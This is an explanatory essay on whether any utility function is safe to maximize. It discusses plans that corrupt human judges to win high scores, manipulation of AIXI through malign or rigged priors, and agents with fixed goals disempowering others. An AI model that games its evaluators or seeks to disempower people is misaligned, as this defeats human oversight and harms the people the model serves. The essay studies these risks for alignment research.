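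Turner and Baker argue that among so many plans there must be some long sequence of commands that damages the judges' thinking as they study it, so that they stop early and write down a huge number. Such a plan need not produce a single diamond, because its score comes from its effect on the judges. In the same essay, they describe a boy who cares only about the ratings his mental model of his mother gives his plans. Once he is clever enough, he finds that the model returns 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9 if he draws strange runes on a blackboard and tilts his head at 63 degrees.

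Turner and Baker do not prove that a plan of this kind exists for a careful group of people. Their case rests on the known weaknesses of human minds and on the number of possible plans, which grows exponentially with plan length. The case is strong against judges who start reading on the first day, because a single success among 10¹⁰⁰ attempts is enough. But it concerns only this one function and gives no reason to think that every utility function is unsafe.

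Dai replied that if he were the judge, he would spend the first 4,999 years carefully improving himself and his AI helpers before looking directly at the plan. If he still wasn't sure he could evaluate it safely, he would return an error code instead of reading it.

The delay also prevents the plan from affecting Dai before he sees it, so the first 4,999 years go the same way for every plan. The original judges had 5,000 years of exposure to each of 10¹⁰⁰ plans, and any one of those encounters could go wrong. Dai's version has a single long preparation, followed by at most a short exposure to each plan. The drawback is that an error in the preparation can affect his judgment of every plan, as it would if he adopted a mad ideology in year 300 and never gave it up.

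The error code also needs a score, and if Dai refused every plan, even the worst would tie for the top. Some acceptable plan must therefore beat a refusal without anyone having to read it. Where doing nothing is acceptable, the scores might look like this:

| Judge's response | Score |
|---|---|
| Refuses to read the plan | 0 |
| Reads the plan and rejects it | 0 |
| No reading needed, because the plan is to do nothing | 1 |
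| Reads the plan and approves it | 2 to 10 |

If the judge refuses every plan, the agent stays idle, which is safe but useless. For the agent to be useful, the judge has to read and approve at least one plan that people could not have written themselves.

Dai's reply therefore supports the claim that a utility function safe to maximize exhaustively exists, because it describes a judge whom the original attack does not obviously defeat and who has a safe response when in doubt. It gives less support to the claim that people could find such a function, because nobody can run the 4,999 years or inspect the person who would result.

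Turner answered that unless the procedure is a perfectly robust mathematical function from plans to grades, "you get hacked". This doesn't show that Dai's judge fails to meet that standard, so it doesn't refute the claim that a utility function safe to maximize exhaustively exists. The standard is also a little too high, because a grader can have flaws as long as the agent cannot exploit them, as Shah noted in a related discussion.

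Turner's answer is still a serious objection to the claim that people could find such a utility function. Dai has to decide whether a plan is safe to read before he reads it. If he knows nothing about the plan, he can only treat all plans alike. If his helpers read it first, some plans will fool them. Turner and Baker had already considered a similar defence, in which any plan that sets off an alarm gets the lowest possible score. They thought building a good enough alarm amounted to the original task of scoring every plan adequately.

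That seems too pessimistic, because an alarm can be crude, whereas a grader has to recognize good plans. An alarm might, for example, reject every plan longer than a page. But a crude alarm also rejects many useful plans, and nobody knows how crude it would have to be to reject all the dangerous ones.

Dai also compared the judges to charitable funders, who read proposals from people who want their money. Some of these applicants may be dishonest, but funders respond by improving their checks, not by concluding that grant-making is hopeless. Turner replied that funders cannot avoid such applicants, whereas someone designing a system from scratch would be unwise to fill it with agents whose only aim is a funder's approval. Another weakness of the comparison is that exhaustive search covers every proposal anyone could write, while funders read only those that people have actually written.

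Dai's examples from religion persuaded Turner that dangerous thoughts are more common than he had supposed. This makes it harder to trust the 4,999 years of preparation, which the judge spends alone with his own ideas and his helpers. Dai instead concluded from the examples that an AI that thought more like a person might also come across ideas that ruin its judgement, since people do so without searching exhaustively.

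### Reading a plan and seeing its outcome

Another commenter thought Turner and Baker had confused a physical judge, whom the agent could drug or bribe, with one that exists only in the agent's calculations. Turner replied that his argument never needed a physical judge. The agent can't drug or bribe an imagined judge, but the function still specifies what that judge would do on reading each plan, and some plans may make the judge "go mad and write down a huge number".

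What the judge gets to see therefore matters. Suppose a plan is a long list of motor commands for a robot arm. A judge who reads the list may fail to predict what the arm will do, and the list itself may spell out something that harms its reader. Now suppose the judge never sees the list and is shown only the true state of the world ten years later. Mistakes of prediction disappear, and so does any advantage from words hidden in the commands. (A real agent could show the judge only its own forecast, which brings in the separate problem of wrong beliefs.)

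The attack can still work, but the plan now has to produce a world that would corrupt anyone who looked at it closely, perhaps one with a ruinous argument painted on every wall. Exhaustive search covers such plans. Turner thinks that a real-world scene could exploit a judge's particular insecurities and painful memories, and that a position in a video game such as *Dota 2* would probably be far harder to use this way.

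Showing the judges less would protect them. If they see only the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions about the outcome, there are only about a million (2²⁰) possible reports, and they could study every one in advance. Reports that short couldn't contain an elaborate deception. But a world might have the right answer to all 20 questions and be terrible in every other way. Yudkowsky makes this objection to giving an AI a list of ten commandments. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and the AI would ignore everything the list left out. A fuller report covers more of what people care about, but it also gives a bad plan more ways to mislead the judge.

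The Last Judge also looks at an outcome, but under much less selection pressure. CEV produces one outcome without searching for one the judge would approve, and the judge accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, Yudkowsky would let the programmers try a different procedure, up to about three attempts in all. He equates this with 1.6 bits of influence over the future, since log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6. He was concerned that programmers who went through many versions would end up choosing the future that suited them. By the same measure, picking one plan out of 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits, so exhaustive search puts far more pressure on a judge. If a judge wrongly accepts one bad outcome in a thousand and all three attempts are bad, there is about a 0.3% chance that the judge accepts at least one. By contrast, an exhaustive search for outcomes the judge would accept will almost certainly find bad ones.

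The Last Judge might also reject a good outcome. Much about the America of 2000 would have horrified an American of 1800, and Yudkowsky is sure that something about even the best future would horrify people today. He accepts this risk more readily, because a rejection leaves humanity no worse off.

### Working out what correct reasoning is

Dai's own proposal directly addresses the second premise. He wants people to solve metaphilosophy, the problem of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it correct. With a full solution, people and AIs could safely think any thought and evaluate any plan. With a partial solution, they might at least be able to identify systematically which thoughts and plans are dangerous to consider, and a judge could use it to decide when to return an error code. Either would help people find a safe utility function by giving them grounds for trusting the judge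 other than the judge's own confidence, which may be just as strong after a plan has corrupted the judge.

*Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* explains why this is hard by comparing philosophy to a theoretical computer that can keep revising its answer. If the computer solves a problem, its answer eventually becomes right and stays right, but an observer can never tell whether that has happened yet. Philosophers likewise keep changing their minds as new arguments arrive. The utility function uses whatever the judges believe after 5,000 years, even if they would have found their mistake in year 6,000. But without a deadline, some verdicts might never become final.

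People who depended on such a machine but could not work out how it operated would want layers of protection around it. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* applies this to philosophy, which leads to familiar proposals for global coordination. *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* concludes that humanity is far from having the problem under control. More recently, Dai wrote that the best option is probably to pause AI development and use genetic enhancement to raise human intelligence. The enhanced people could then solve metaphilosophy and leave the rest of philosophy to superintelligent AI, or decide for themselves what to do next. Under this plan, a shorter version of the 4,999 years would happen in the real world before anyone built the machine, and other people could observe it.

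## Whether idealized values have a single answer

Different procedures for ideal reflection may give the same plan different scores. If no procedure is uniquely correct, there may be no fact about what a person would want on reflection, and so nothing for a utility function to represent. This problem would remain even if no plan could fool or corrupt a judge.

### When the order of arguments matters

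Dai argued in the discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* that different life experiences make a different person with different values. He concluded that watching what people did in Shah's simulated worlds would not reveal one complete and consistent utility function.

Shah suggested keeping the person's real memories and adding simulated experiences only from the present onward. This avoids imaginary childhoods, but the person can still develop in many directions from today. Shah agreed that someone who hears a convincing moral argument A but not argument B could end up with different goals from someone who hears B but not A.

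Hearing the arguments on both sides may not lead a person to a single answer, because the order can matter. Suppose a woman cares about liberty and comfort, and gives liberty a weight of 50 out of 100. Argument A moves that weight halfway from its current value to 100, and argument B moves it halfway to 0. She ends at 37.5 if she hears A first and at 62.5 if she hears B first.

| Order | Weight on liberty at the start | After one argument | After both |
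|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 50 | 75 | 37.5 |
| B, then A | 50 | 25 | 62.5 |

The same woman ends up caring more about comfort in one case and more about liberty in the other. Extra time does not settle the matter, because if she keeps rehearsing the two arguments in turn, her weight on liberty will eventually alternate between about 67 and 33 forever. If she had to stop at a deadline, her answer would depend on when it fell. Real people may do better, since they could notice the pattern and correct for it. But the example shows that two people can start out alike, learn exactly the same things and still disagree.

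Shah first thought that if values depend on experience in this way, any attempt to have an AI maximize the true human utility function was doomed. Dai was less pessimistic and proposed that the AI first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, for example in a safe place with time to talk and think. It would then learn the full utility function only from lives that went that way. Shah pointed out that this assumes people can be mistaken about everything except how they want their lives to go. Dai conceded that he was almost certainly mistaken about that too. He said he wanted freedom from manipulation only because he didn't know how to let an AI argue with him about his values safely. Shah thought the AI might still find a function close enough to the true one to produce a great future.

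A commenter called Lukas thought it trivially true that he would have different values if he had read Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer. He found undetermined values mildly disconcerting but "not necessarily that bad". He hopes that the order of arguments alone will rarely turn something he now considers very important into something that doesn't matter at all. Nobody in the discussion had evidence for this. If he is right, the woman's possible future selves disagree about how to trade liberty against comfort, but they all reject a plan that destroys both.

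### Ideal advisers

Philosophers had been debating similar questions for decades, because many of them define a person's good as what that person would want if fully informed. In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who reasons without error and has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body, mind and circumstances. Lonnie's good is what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place, which is clear liquids. Railton does not use what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because Lonnie may need information that Lonnie-Plus already has.

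Railton says that if the adviser finds several options equally good, the person's good is "just pluralistic". He takes more seriously the possibility that the adviser's condition is not definite enough to yield an answer. He replies that people can often tell how learning one fact would change a desire, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. A long series of such steps might lead to the fully informed adviser, if their order doesn't affect the result. Railton calls this "a big 'if'", and the order does affect the result in the case of the woman who cares about liberty and comfort.

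David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay co-written by the LessWrong user crazy88, applies his objections to coherent extrapolated volition. One objection is that people's outlooks change, so a person has a different ideal adviser at each moment of life, and these advisers may disagree.

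Sobel also objects that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil the ability to judge another. For example, someone who has kissed many people can't experience a first kiss as a beginner would. An adviser could avoid this by living each possible life with no memory of the others, then recovering all the memories at the end. But an adviser who remembers thousands of lives might be a poor judge of any of them, or go mad. An adviser used to perfection might also decide that the ordinary person would be better off dead.

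Yudkowsky answered several of these objections in the comments. He doubts that having lived a life always makes someone a better judge of it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that as a reason to give him any. He thinks an AI should model as many advisers as its hardware allows, and he favours Nick Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which different extrapolated versions of a person vote and trade with one another. Another commenter asked why a parliament should settle conflicts within one person when philosophers do not accept it as a solution to conflicts between people. This seems a fair objection to any claim that the parliament finds the true answer, because different voting rules would produce different winners. But crazy88 and the co-author only want the parliament to help an AI learn what people value, accurately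 enough to produce a good future. An ideal-adviser theory is harder to defend because it has to define what is good for a person in every case.

Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that such an adviser makes sense, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her article. Someone might have to choose between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". To appreciate each life fully, the adviser would need to take on its character, and a person who can take on any character has none of their own on which to base a preference. Rosati also argued that a person may not care what the adviser wants, much as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order it because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would. Norlin thinks she shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He adds that her arguments don't apply to accounts that give people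 only as much information as they can take in.

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should prefer idealized desires to actual ones. Checking a watch's batteries makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct and new batteries would improve nothing. So if people's responses make things valuable, Enoch argued, there seems to be no reason to improve the responses first.

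Sobel defended idealization against Enoch in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), even though he had attacked full-information accounts himself. He argued that accurate information directs a person's desires at the real options. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible, wants a marriage unlike the one she would get. Similarly, ice-cream tasters clean their palates between flavours so that they respond to the flavour itself, and they can do this without deciding beforehand which flavour ought to win. Enoch disputed this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

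Sobel's defence gives a good reason to tell the judges what each plan would really be like, but it does not specify the order in which they should learn things or how to resolve a conflict between two things they want for their own sake.

### The objection premise by premise

The strongest case against a safe function combines these points:

1. What a person would value on ideal reflection is whatever some procedure of reflection would lead them to value. No independent standard exists for the result to match.
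2. Different reasonable procedures would lead the same person to different final values.
3. Nothing makes one of these procedures the right one.
4. There is therefore no single fact about the person's idealized values.
5. A utility function is safe to maximize only if it captures those values.
6. So no utility function is safe to maximize.

Moral realists reject premise 1. If some things are good regardless of what anyone thinks of them, people can judge a procedure by how well it finds those things, just as they judge a watch by how accurately it tells the time.

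Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and nobody has run the procedures. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a reason to take it seriously in *An even deeper atheism*. He quotes Yudkowsky's argument that failed predictions correct an AI's false beliefs, but nothing similar corrects its utility function. Yudkowsky concludes that many different sets of values can survive reflection. Carlsmith asks which part of this does not apply to humans, whose minds also contain conflicting impulses.

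Carlsmith also discusses premise 3 and considers three ways to choose a procedure. People could look for one that the facts alone favour, and full information is the obvious candidate. But the woman could know everything about liberty and comfort and still not know how much of one to give up for the other. She could instead choose the procedure she now prefers, but she may be torn about that too. The choice would also prevent her from correcting her present opinions about reflection, even if she later found that the procedure destroyed something she loved. Or she could use the procedure she would choose after ideal reflection, but this is circular. Many bad procedures would also pass that test, since a person brainwashed into loving paperclips might well be grateful for the brainwashing.

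He concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing, and cannot simply discover them by asking what some hypothetical self would want. But he thinks nearly all of his plausible idealized selves would agree that devoting his resources to torturing cats would be a mistake.

That much agreement casts doubt on premise 5. Safety requires the top-scoring plan to be acceptable, and a plan can be acceptable to people who would each have preferred a different one. Suppose the woman has only the two outcomes above, with a weight on liberty of 62.5 or 37.5. Each plan provides an amount of liberty and an amount of comfort, each measured out of 100. Each future self scores a plan by the weighted average of the two amounts and accepts any plan that scores above 60.

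| Plan | Liberty | Comfort | Score if A came last | Score if B came last | Do both accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote homestead | 90 | 20 | 64 | 46 | No |
| Luxurious compound she may not leave | 20 | 90 | 46 | 64 | No |
| Ordinary town | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | Yes |
| Labour camp | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | No |

One of her future selves likes the homestead best and the other prefers the compound, so there is no fact about which plan is best for her. But both accept the town. If a function gives 1 to plans both selves accept and 0 to the rest, only the town scores 1, so maximizing it is safe whichever argument she hears last.

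The same construction works for any number of procedures. Let $A_i$ be the set of plans acceptable under procedure $i$. If at least one plan belongs to every $A_i$, a function that gives 1 to all such plans and 0 to the others is safe by every procedure. Indeterminacy therefore refutes the claim that exactly one function captures a person's idealized values, but not the claim that a safe function exists. Safe functions are not unique in any case, because changing the labour camp's score from 0 to −1 gives a different function that is just as safe.

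A comment on *Against utilitarianism*, the writer gwern's outline of Sobel's 1994 argument, makes a related point about vagueness. A good definition of baldness should not draw a sharp line between two heads that differ by one hair. Similarly, an account of well-being can fail to rank two lives, because some informed versions of a person would recommend one and some the other, and still rank plenty of other lives clearly.

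The reply works only if the two selves would accept some of the same plans. If both accepted only plans that scored above 63, one would accept the homestead and the other would accept the compound. Each would still have her own safe function. Whether the woman today has one depends on whether she is content to let either future self decide, which she can choose now.

### Four populations that no function can rank

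Even people who agree on some very plausible principles may find that no utility function satisfies them all. Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* uses such a result, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, to argue that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do most kinds of intellectual work, should not have a utility function. The result concerns populations of different sizes and has four conditions, each assuming that other things are equal.

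- *Quality.* At least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population, however large, whose members all have lives barely worth living.
- *Dominance addition.* Making everyone better off, and also adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make things worse.
- *Inequality aversion.* Take a group of well-off people and any two lower levels of welfare. There is some larger group at the lowest level such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to be at the middle level.
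- *Egalitarian dominance.* If everyone in a perfectly equal population is better off than everyone in another population of the same size, the equal population is better.

To see the clash, let 100 stand for very high welfare and anything from 1 to 3 for a life barely worth living. Suppose ten people at 100 satisfy the quality condition, and 990 people are enough for inequality aversion.

| Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
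|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 10 people at 101 and 990 at 1 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 1,000 people at 2 | 2,000 | 2 |
| 1,000 people at 3 | 3,000 | 3 |

Start with the ten people at 100. Raise them to 101 and add 990 people at 1, and by dominance addition the result is no worse. Now put everyone at 2. By inequality aversion this is no worse either. Raising all 1,000 people from 2 to 3 is a definite improvement, by egalitarian dominance. So 1,000 people at 3 must be better than ten people at 100. But the quality condition requires the ten people to be at least as good as the thousand. A utility function that met all four conditions would have to satisfy

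$$U(10\text{ at }100)\ge U(1{,}000\text{ at }3)>U(1{,}000\text{ at }2)\ge U(\text{mixed})\ge U(10\text{ at }100),$$

where "mixed" is the population with people at 101 and at 1. No number is greater than itself, so no such function exists. If inequality aversion needed more than 990 people, the same argument would work with the larger number.

Familiar moral theories avoid the conflict by giving up a condition. Adding up welfare ranks 1,000 people at 3 as the best of the four populations, which breaks the quality condition, a kind of result philosophers call the Repugnant Conclusion. Averaging welfare breaks dominance addition, because adding the extra people lowers the average from 100 to 2 even though nobody is worse off.

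Eckersley does not think learning from human feedback would help, because people's choices between pairs of populations would contain the same cycle. He considers it irresponsible to build one of the unwelcome conclusions into a powerful system while people are so unsure and divided about which to accept. He proposes making the system's objectives uncertain.

One way to do this is to let the system leave some of the four comparisons open, but it has to leave at least two. If it accepted every step from ten people at 100 to 1,000 people at 3, it would have to conclude that the thousand were better, so it could not leave only that comparison undecided.

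A system could also assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the conditions' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 100%, which means at least one of them is 25% or higher. The system can do no better than to split its belief evenly among four rankings that each break a different condition. Eckersley proves the general version, in which a cycle of *n* + 1 steps leaves some condition with at least a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being broken.

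Given this uncertainty, the system could act only when one option is more likely to be best than the next by some set margin, and otherwise ask a person. Eckersley also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives.

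The protection comes from the rule that makes the system stop and ask. The probabilities alone would not be enough, because if a system attached numbers to each ranking and maximized their average, that average would be a single utility function, which would also have to break one of the conditions.

Arrhenius's theorem also doesn't rule out a safe function. A function that gives 1 to the ten people at 100 and 0 to the other populations violates egalitarian dominance, because it scores 1,000 people at 3 no higher than 1,000 people at 2. But its only top-scoring outcome is the ten happy people, and if that outcome is acceptable, the function is safe. The theorem would rule out a safe function if an outcome were acceptable only when no available alternative was better, because the four conditions together imply that each of these populations is worse than some other. Safety requires less than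 that, and people who disagree about which condition to drop may still find the same outcome tolerable.

### Safe for whom

So far the possible judges have been versions of one person, or people who share some principles. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith considers people whose values really differ. He starts from Yudkowsky's view that human value is fragile, meaning that an AI optimizing the future for nearly the right values could still make it worthless. For example, an AI that understood everything about human value except boredom might repeat a single perfect experience forever.

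Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with that future, or with one in which people live in machines that simulate pleasant experiences. If they still thought so after reflection, their ideal future would be nearly worthless by Yudkowsky's standards, making them "paperclippers" relative to him, like the imaginary AI that turns the universe into paperclips. Carlsmith also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups agree about most everyday cases, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

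If small differences in values are disastrous under extreme optimization, and people's idealized values differ at least slightly, then a function that is safe for one person is unsafe for others. The same reasoning applies to a person and their future self, because a book or a love affair might change the person's values. People who followed this reasoning consistently would trust nobody with unlimited power except their present selves.

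Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer would. He also repeats the researcher Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples of small differences, such as removing boredom or consciousness, are rather special. But he is equally unwilling to assume that everybody would agree after enough thought, an assumption he calls a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

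A commenter on the essay objected that the argument implies ordinary population growth is a threat, since every newborn has slightly different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Yet the commenter doubted that a world of 800 million people would be better for them than one of 8 billion. This is a good reason not to fear other people's values as such, but it is less reassuring about a maximizer, because none of the 8 billion can remake the world alone. Carlsmith suggests that the problem is partly the balance of power, and that people with different values live together in part because nobody has to find out what the others would do as dictators.

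Whether a safe utility function exists for a group depends on which plans its members accept. The members can be different people, or versions of one person produced by different idealization procedures.

| What the members accept | What follows |
|---|---|
| At least one member accepts no available plan | No function is safe for that member, or for the group |
| Each member accepts some plan, but no plan is acceptable to all | Each member has a safe function, but the group has none |
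| At least one plan is acceptable to all | Many functions are safe for the whole group |

Even complete egoists can be in the last position. Suppose Bob cares only about his own share of resources, and Sally only about hers. If either ruled alone, the result would be as bad for the other as a paperclip maximizer. But if Bob will accept any plan that gives him at least 30% of everything, and Sally any plan that gives her at least 40%, both will accept an equal split, and a function that ranks it highest is safe for both. If each insists on at least 60%, no function is safe for both. In general, a single function can be safe for a group of people who care only about their own shares when the smallest shares they will accept add up to no more than 100%.

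Some disagreements cannot be settled by dividing things up. One person might find any future with suffering unacceptable, however far away the suffering is. Another might find any future without human life unacceptable, and think that a human life needs some hardship and grief. Giving them a galaxy each would satisfy only the second person.

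## The right utility function with the wrong beliefs

Turner allowed that some utility functions might be safe for AIXI to maximize, but added in a footnote that AIXI's prior "is malign and possibly unsafe". A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with before it sees any evidence. AIXI's prior consists of the weights it gives to programs, and its predictions depend on those weights.

Suppose a machine controls a dam and is built to minimize deaths, which everyone agrees is the right goal. If it opens the gates, 100 people drown. If it keeps them shut and the dam bursts, 10,000 people die. The true chance of a burst is one in a million, so keeping the gates shut means 0.01 expected deaths. But the machine believes the chance is 2%, which would mean 200 expected deaths. It therefore opens the gates and drowns 100 people, even though its utility function is right and it overlooked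 no plan.

In symbols, the agent scores a plan $p$ by

$$\sum_h P(h\mid p)\,u(h)$$

where $u(h)$ is the utility of history $h$, and $P(h\mid p)$ is the probability the agent gives to $h$ if it carries out $p$. A different $P$ can put a different plan on top.

Wrong beliefs endanger only utility functions that depend on outcomes. The bubble-gum function scores plans directly, so it requires no predictions, and a function over histories can likewise reward the agent only for following a chosen plan. But people want a capable machine mainly for the outcomes it can produce.

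### A prior that enforces any habit

AIXI's prior weights programs by their length, which depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters little for pure prediction, because switching languages adds at most a fixed number of errors. Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that AIXI has no such guarantee. For any policy a computer could follow, they constructed a prior that makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as AIXI expects it to earn more than some tiny amount.

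Let $\xi$ stand for AIXI's ordinary beliefs, and let the policy be "always press the left button". Leike and Hutter define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent keeps to the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ pays a reward of 0, and it pays 0 forever after. They call this hell. The new prior mixes the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

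Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The two weights don't have to add up to 1, since only their ratio affects the agent's choice. Like the original, the mixture gives some weight to every computable environment.

While the agent presses left, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so its observations leave the probability of $\nu$ at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Suppose that $\varepsilon=0.01$, rewards range from 0 to 1, and under ordinary beliefs the left button leads to an average reward of 0.1 and the right button to 0.9.

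| Action | Reward if $\nu$ is true (99.01%) | Reward if $\xi$ is right (0.99%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press left | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Press right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0089 |

The agent presses left. After a million presses the figures are the same, because only pressing right could show that hell does not exist. Raising the right button's reward to the maximum of 1 would lift its expected reward only to 0.0099. The agent will try something else only when it expects almost no reward from the left button. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the result to other classes of environments by building a separate hell version of each environment and giving it far more weight than the original.

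A second construction applies to agents with a fixed lifetime. For every environment in which the left button gives a reward and the right button doesn't, the prior includes an equally weighted environment with the buttons swapped. It does this separately for each step of the agent's life, so all policies have the same expected reward. If the utility function depends only on what the agent observes, every plan is optimal, and the function is safe only if people would accept every plan.

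These results also qualify the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent. *From AGI to ASI* notes that no agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's own prior, though others can do better in particular environments. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI with a badly chosen prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an intelligence measure that uses a different language. For some languages, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as possible.

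A strange prior can even make a dangerous utility function harmless. Suppose AIXI is rewarded for making paperclips, but its prior makes it expect hell if it ever acts. As long as it expects idleness to earn even slightly more than $\varepsilon$, it stays idle. Someone who inspected only the utility functions would wrongly call this machine dangerous and the dam machine safe.

Leike and Hutter consider the languages behind these priors unnatural but know of no good definition of a natural language. One idea is to accept only languages that a short program can translate to and from some reference language. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, programs in the ordinary language need only 7 extra bits to run in the bad one. Translation the other way has to include a description of the policy, so the rule might exclude languages built around complicated policies, but it could still allow one built around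 "always press left", which has a very short description. Someone would also have to choose the reference language.

Forcing the agent to explore would break its habit of pressing the left button. An agent called BayesExp explores this way, and its average performance eventually approaches the best possible whatever language it starts with. But it can meet this standard by walking into a trap it can't escape and then behaving optimally there. It also has to try actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. If the agent controlled a dam, this exploration could do as much harm as its wrong beliefs.

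### Inhabitants of simple universes

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that AIXI's ordinary prior, known as the universal prior, may be malign even if nobody has rigged the language. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) restates the argument roughly as follows.

1. The prior penalizes programs for length but not for running time. A short program that simulates an entire universe for billions of years can therefore have substantial weight.
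2. Intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes and spread through them.
3. The beings discover that their universe has simple laws, so agents elsewhere who use this prior are giving it weight. If they care about what happens in other universes, they have a reason to influence those agents' predictions.
4. They simulate worlds like ours to work out what such an agent will observe. They then write these observations wherever a short program would be likely to read them. The program predicts correctly, so it survives when the agent eliminates those that don't.
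5. When the agent faces an important decision, they change the output to favour the action they want.

The best explanation of a camera's data could involve another universe, absurd as that may seem. Xu compares it to an imaginary programming language in which programmers must type every letter ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program in that language would be a brief command to run ordinary Python, followed by the real program in quotation marks.

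The true explanation is also long, because it has to specify the laws of our universe and then pick out one camera from everything in it. Xu guesses that it takes at least a million bytes to match the data of an agent that uses this prior for an important decision. He estimates that it takes 10 to 1,000 bytes to specify a universe with intelligent inhabitants and a rule for reading data out of it. His lowest figures come from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules.

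The beings can also ignore agents whose programming language makes the beings' universe look complicated. Xu thinks this lets them concentrate a million to a billion times more strongly on the rest. If only one decision in a thousand is important, focusing on those decisions gains them another factor of 1,000. Together these gains are worth about 30 to 40 bits of program length.

The agent's belief depends on which program is shorter, and by how much. If the beings' program is 10 bits shorter than the honest one, it has 1,024 times the weight, and the agent assigns a 99.9% probability to being in their simulation. If it is 10 bits longer, that probability is 0.1%. Nobody knows the real difference, and no algorithm can find the shortest program in every case.

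An AIXI with a perfect utility function for human welfare could be manipulated in this way. Its leading hypothesis would predict disaster for humanity unless it did what the beings wanted, so it would obey them out of concern for people.

One objection is that a program that predicts well and then cheats must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu replies that the program specifies a universe and the cheating follows from what its inhabitants decide to do, so the program contains no instruction to cheat.

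A more serious objection is that the beings cannot tell where the program reads its output. In *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano debates this with a critic who imagines a machine with 80 output instructions, each with three equally likely settings. The beings would face 3⁸⁰ possibilities, about 10³⁸, and nothing in their world would favour any of them. Christiano answers that they can send the same message through many channels at once, such as huge clumps of matter or unusually energetic collisions. An honest program also has to find its output, and he thinks these channels are more likely places to read from than an ordinary camera on Earth. He seems right to compare the two, since the beings only have to do better than the honest program, but this doesn't show that they would.

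*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) also raises a difficulty about computing power. The beings have to predict agents who run a calculation that takes an enormous amount of computing power, and they must do it from inside one of the programs in that calculation. The argument works only if controlling the prior's output takes much less power than using the prior. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, because algorithms that solve the same problem often differ greatly in efficiency.

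The effects of different universes might also cancel out. But weights fall exponentially with length, so the simplest universe of this kind might dominate the others.

Cole Wyeth long doubted the argument, but partly changed his mind after discussing it with other researchers. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) lists what the argument still requires. The other universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early, have vast computing power to spare, and contain beings who care a great deal about universes they will never visit. Every important moment that passes without interference also counts against the hypothesis, although the agent might still give it weight for many years. Wyeth guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". The argument is a good reason not to assume that AIXI's beliefs are harmless, but its estimates are too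 rough to support a confident prediction of disaster.

The problem may not depend on the universal prior. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an honest machine that predicts whether a future president will approve of going to war with aliens. The machine infers that simulations of such a pivotal moment probably outnumber real cases and that the simulators probably share the aliens' values, so it predicts that the president will approve of surrender.

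Matolcsi thinks the main mistake was to ask for a probability without considering the stakes. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated decisions for each real one, but the real one affects a million times as much. The real case then contributes 1,000 times as much to the expected value, so the machine should act as if its decision were real. A function that counts real consequences can therefore partly make up for odd beliefs, but a function of observations alone can't, because the real and simulated machines observe the same things. The remedy is incomplete, since Matolcsi notes that simulators might control a huge universe and offer rewards there.

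### When the agent is part of its world

In a review of Xu's essay, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy traces the problem to an assumption behind AIXI and many other designs, in which the agent forms hypotheses about its own stream of data as if it watched the world from outside. In her analogy, wizards summon a godlike being to save their world. The being quickly understands the world's laws but keeps asking why it is the summoned being and not a milkmaid. The laws don't explain this, but the hypothesis that somebody is simulating exactly its point of view does, so the being sets out to please the simulators. Wyeth observes that an agent using the universal prior does not expect to be running on a computer. An agent that knew it was a physical machine might find its own viewpoint less surprising.

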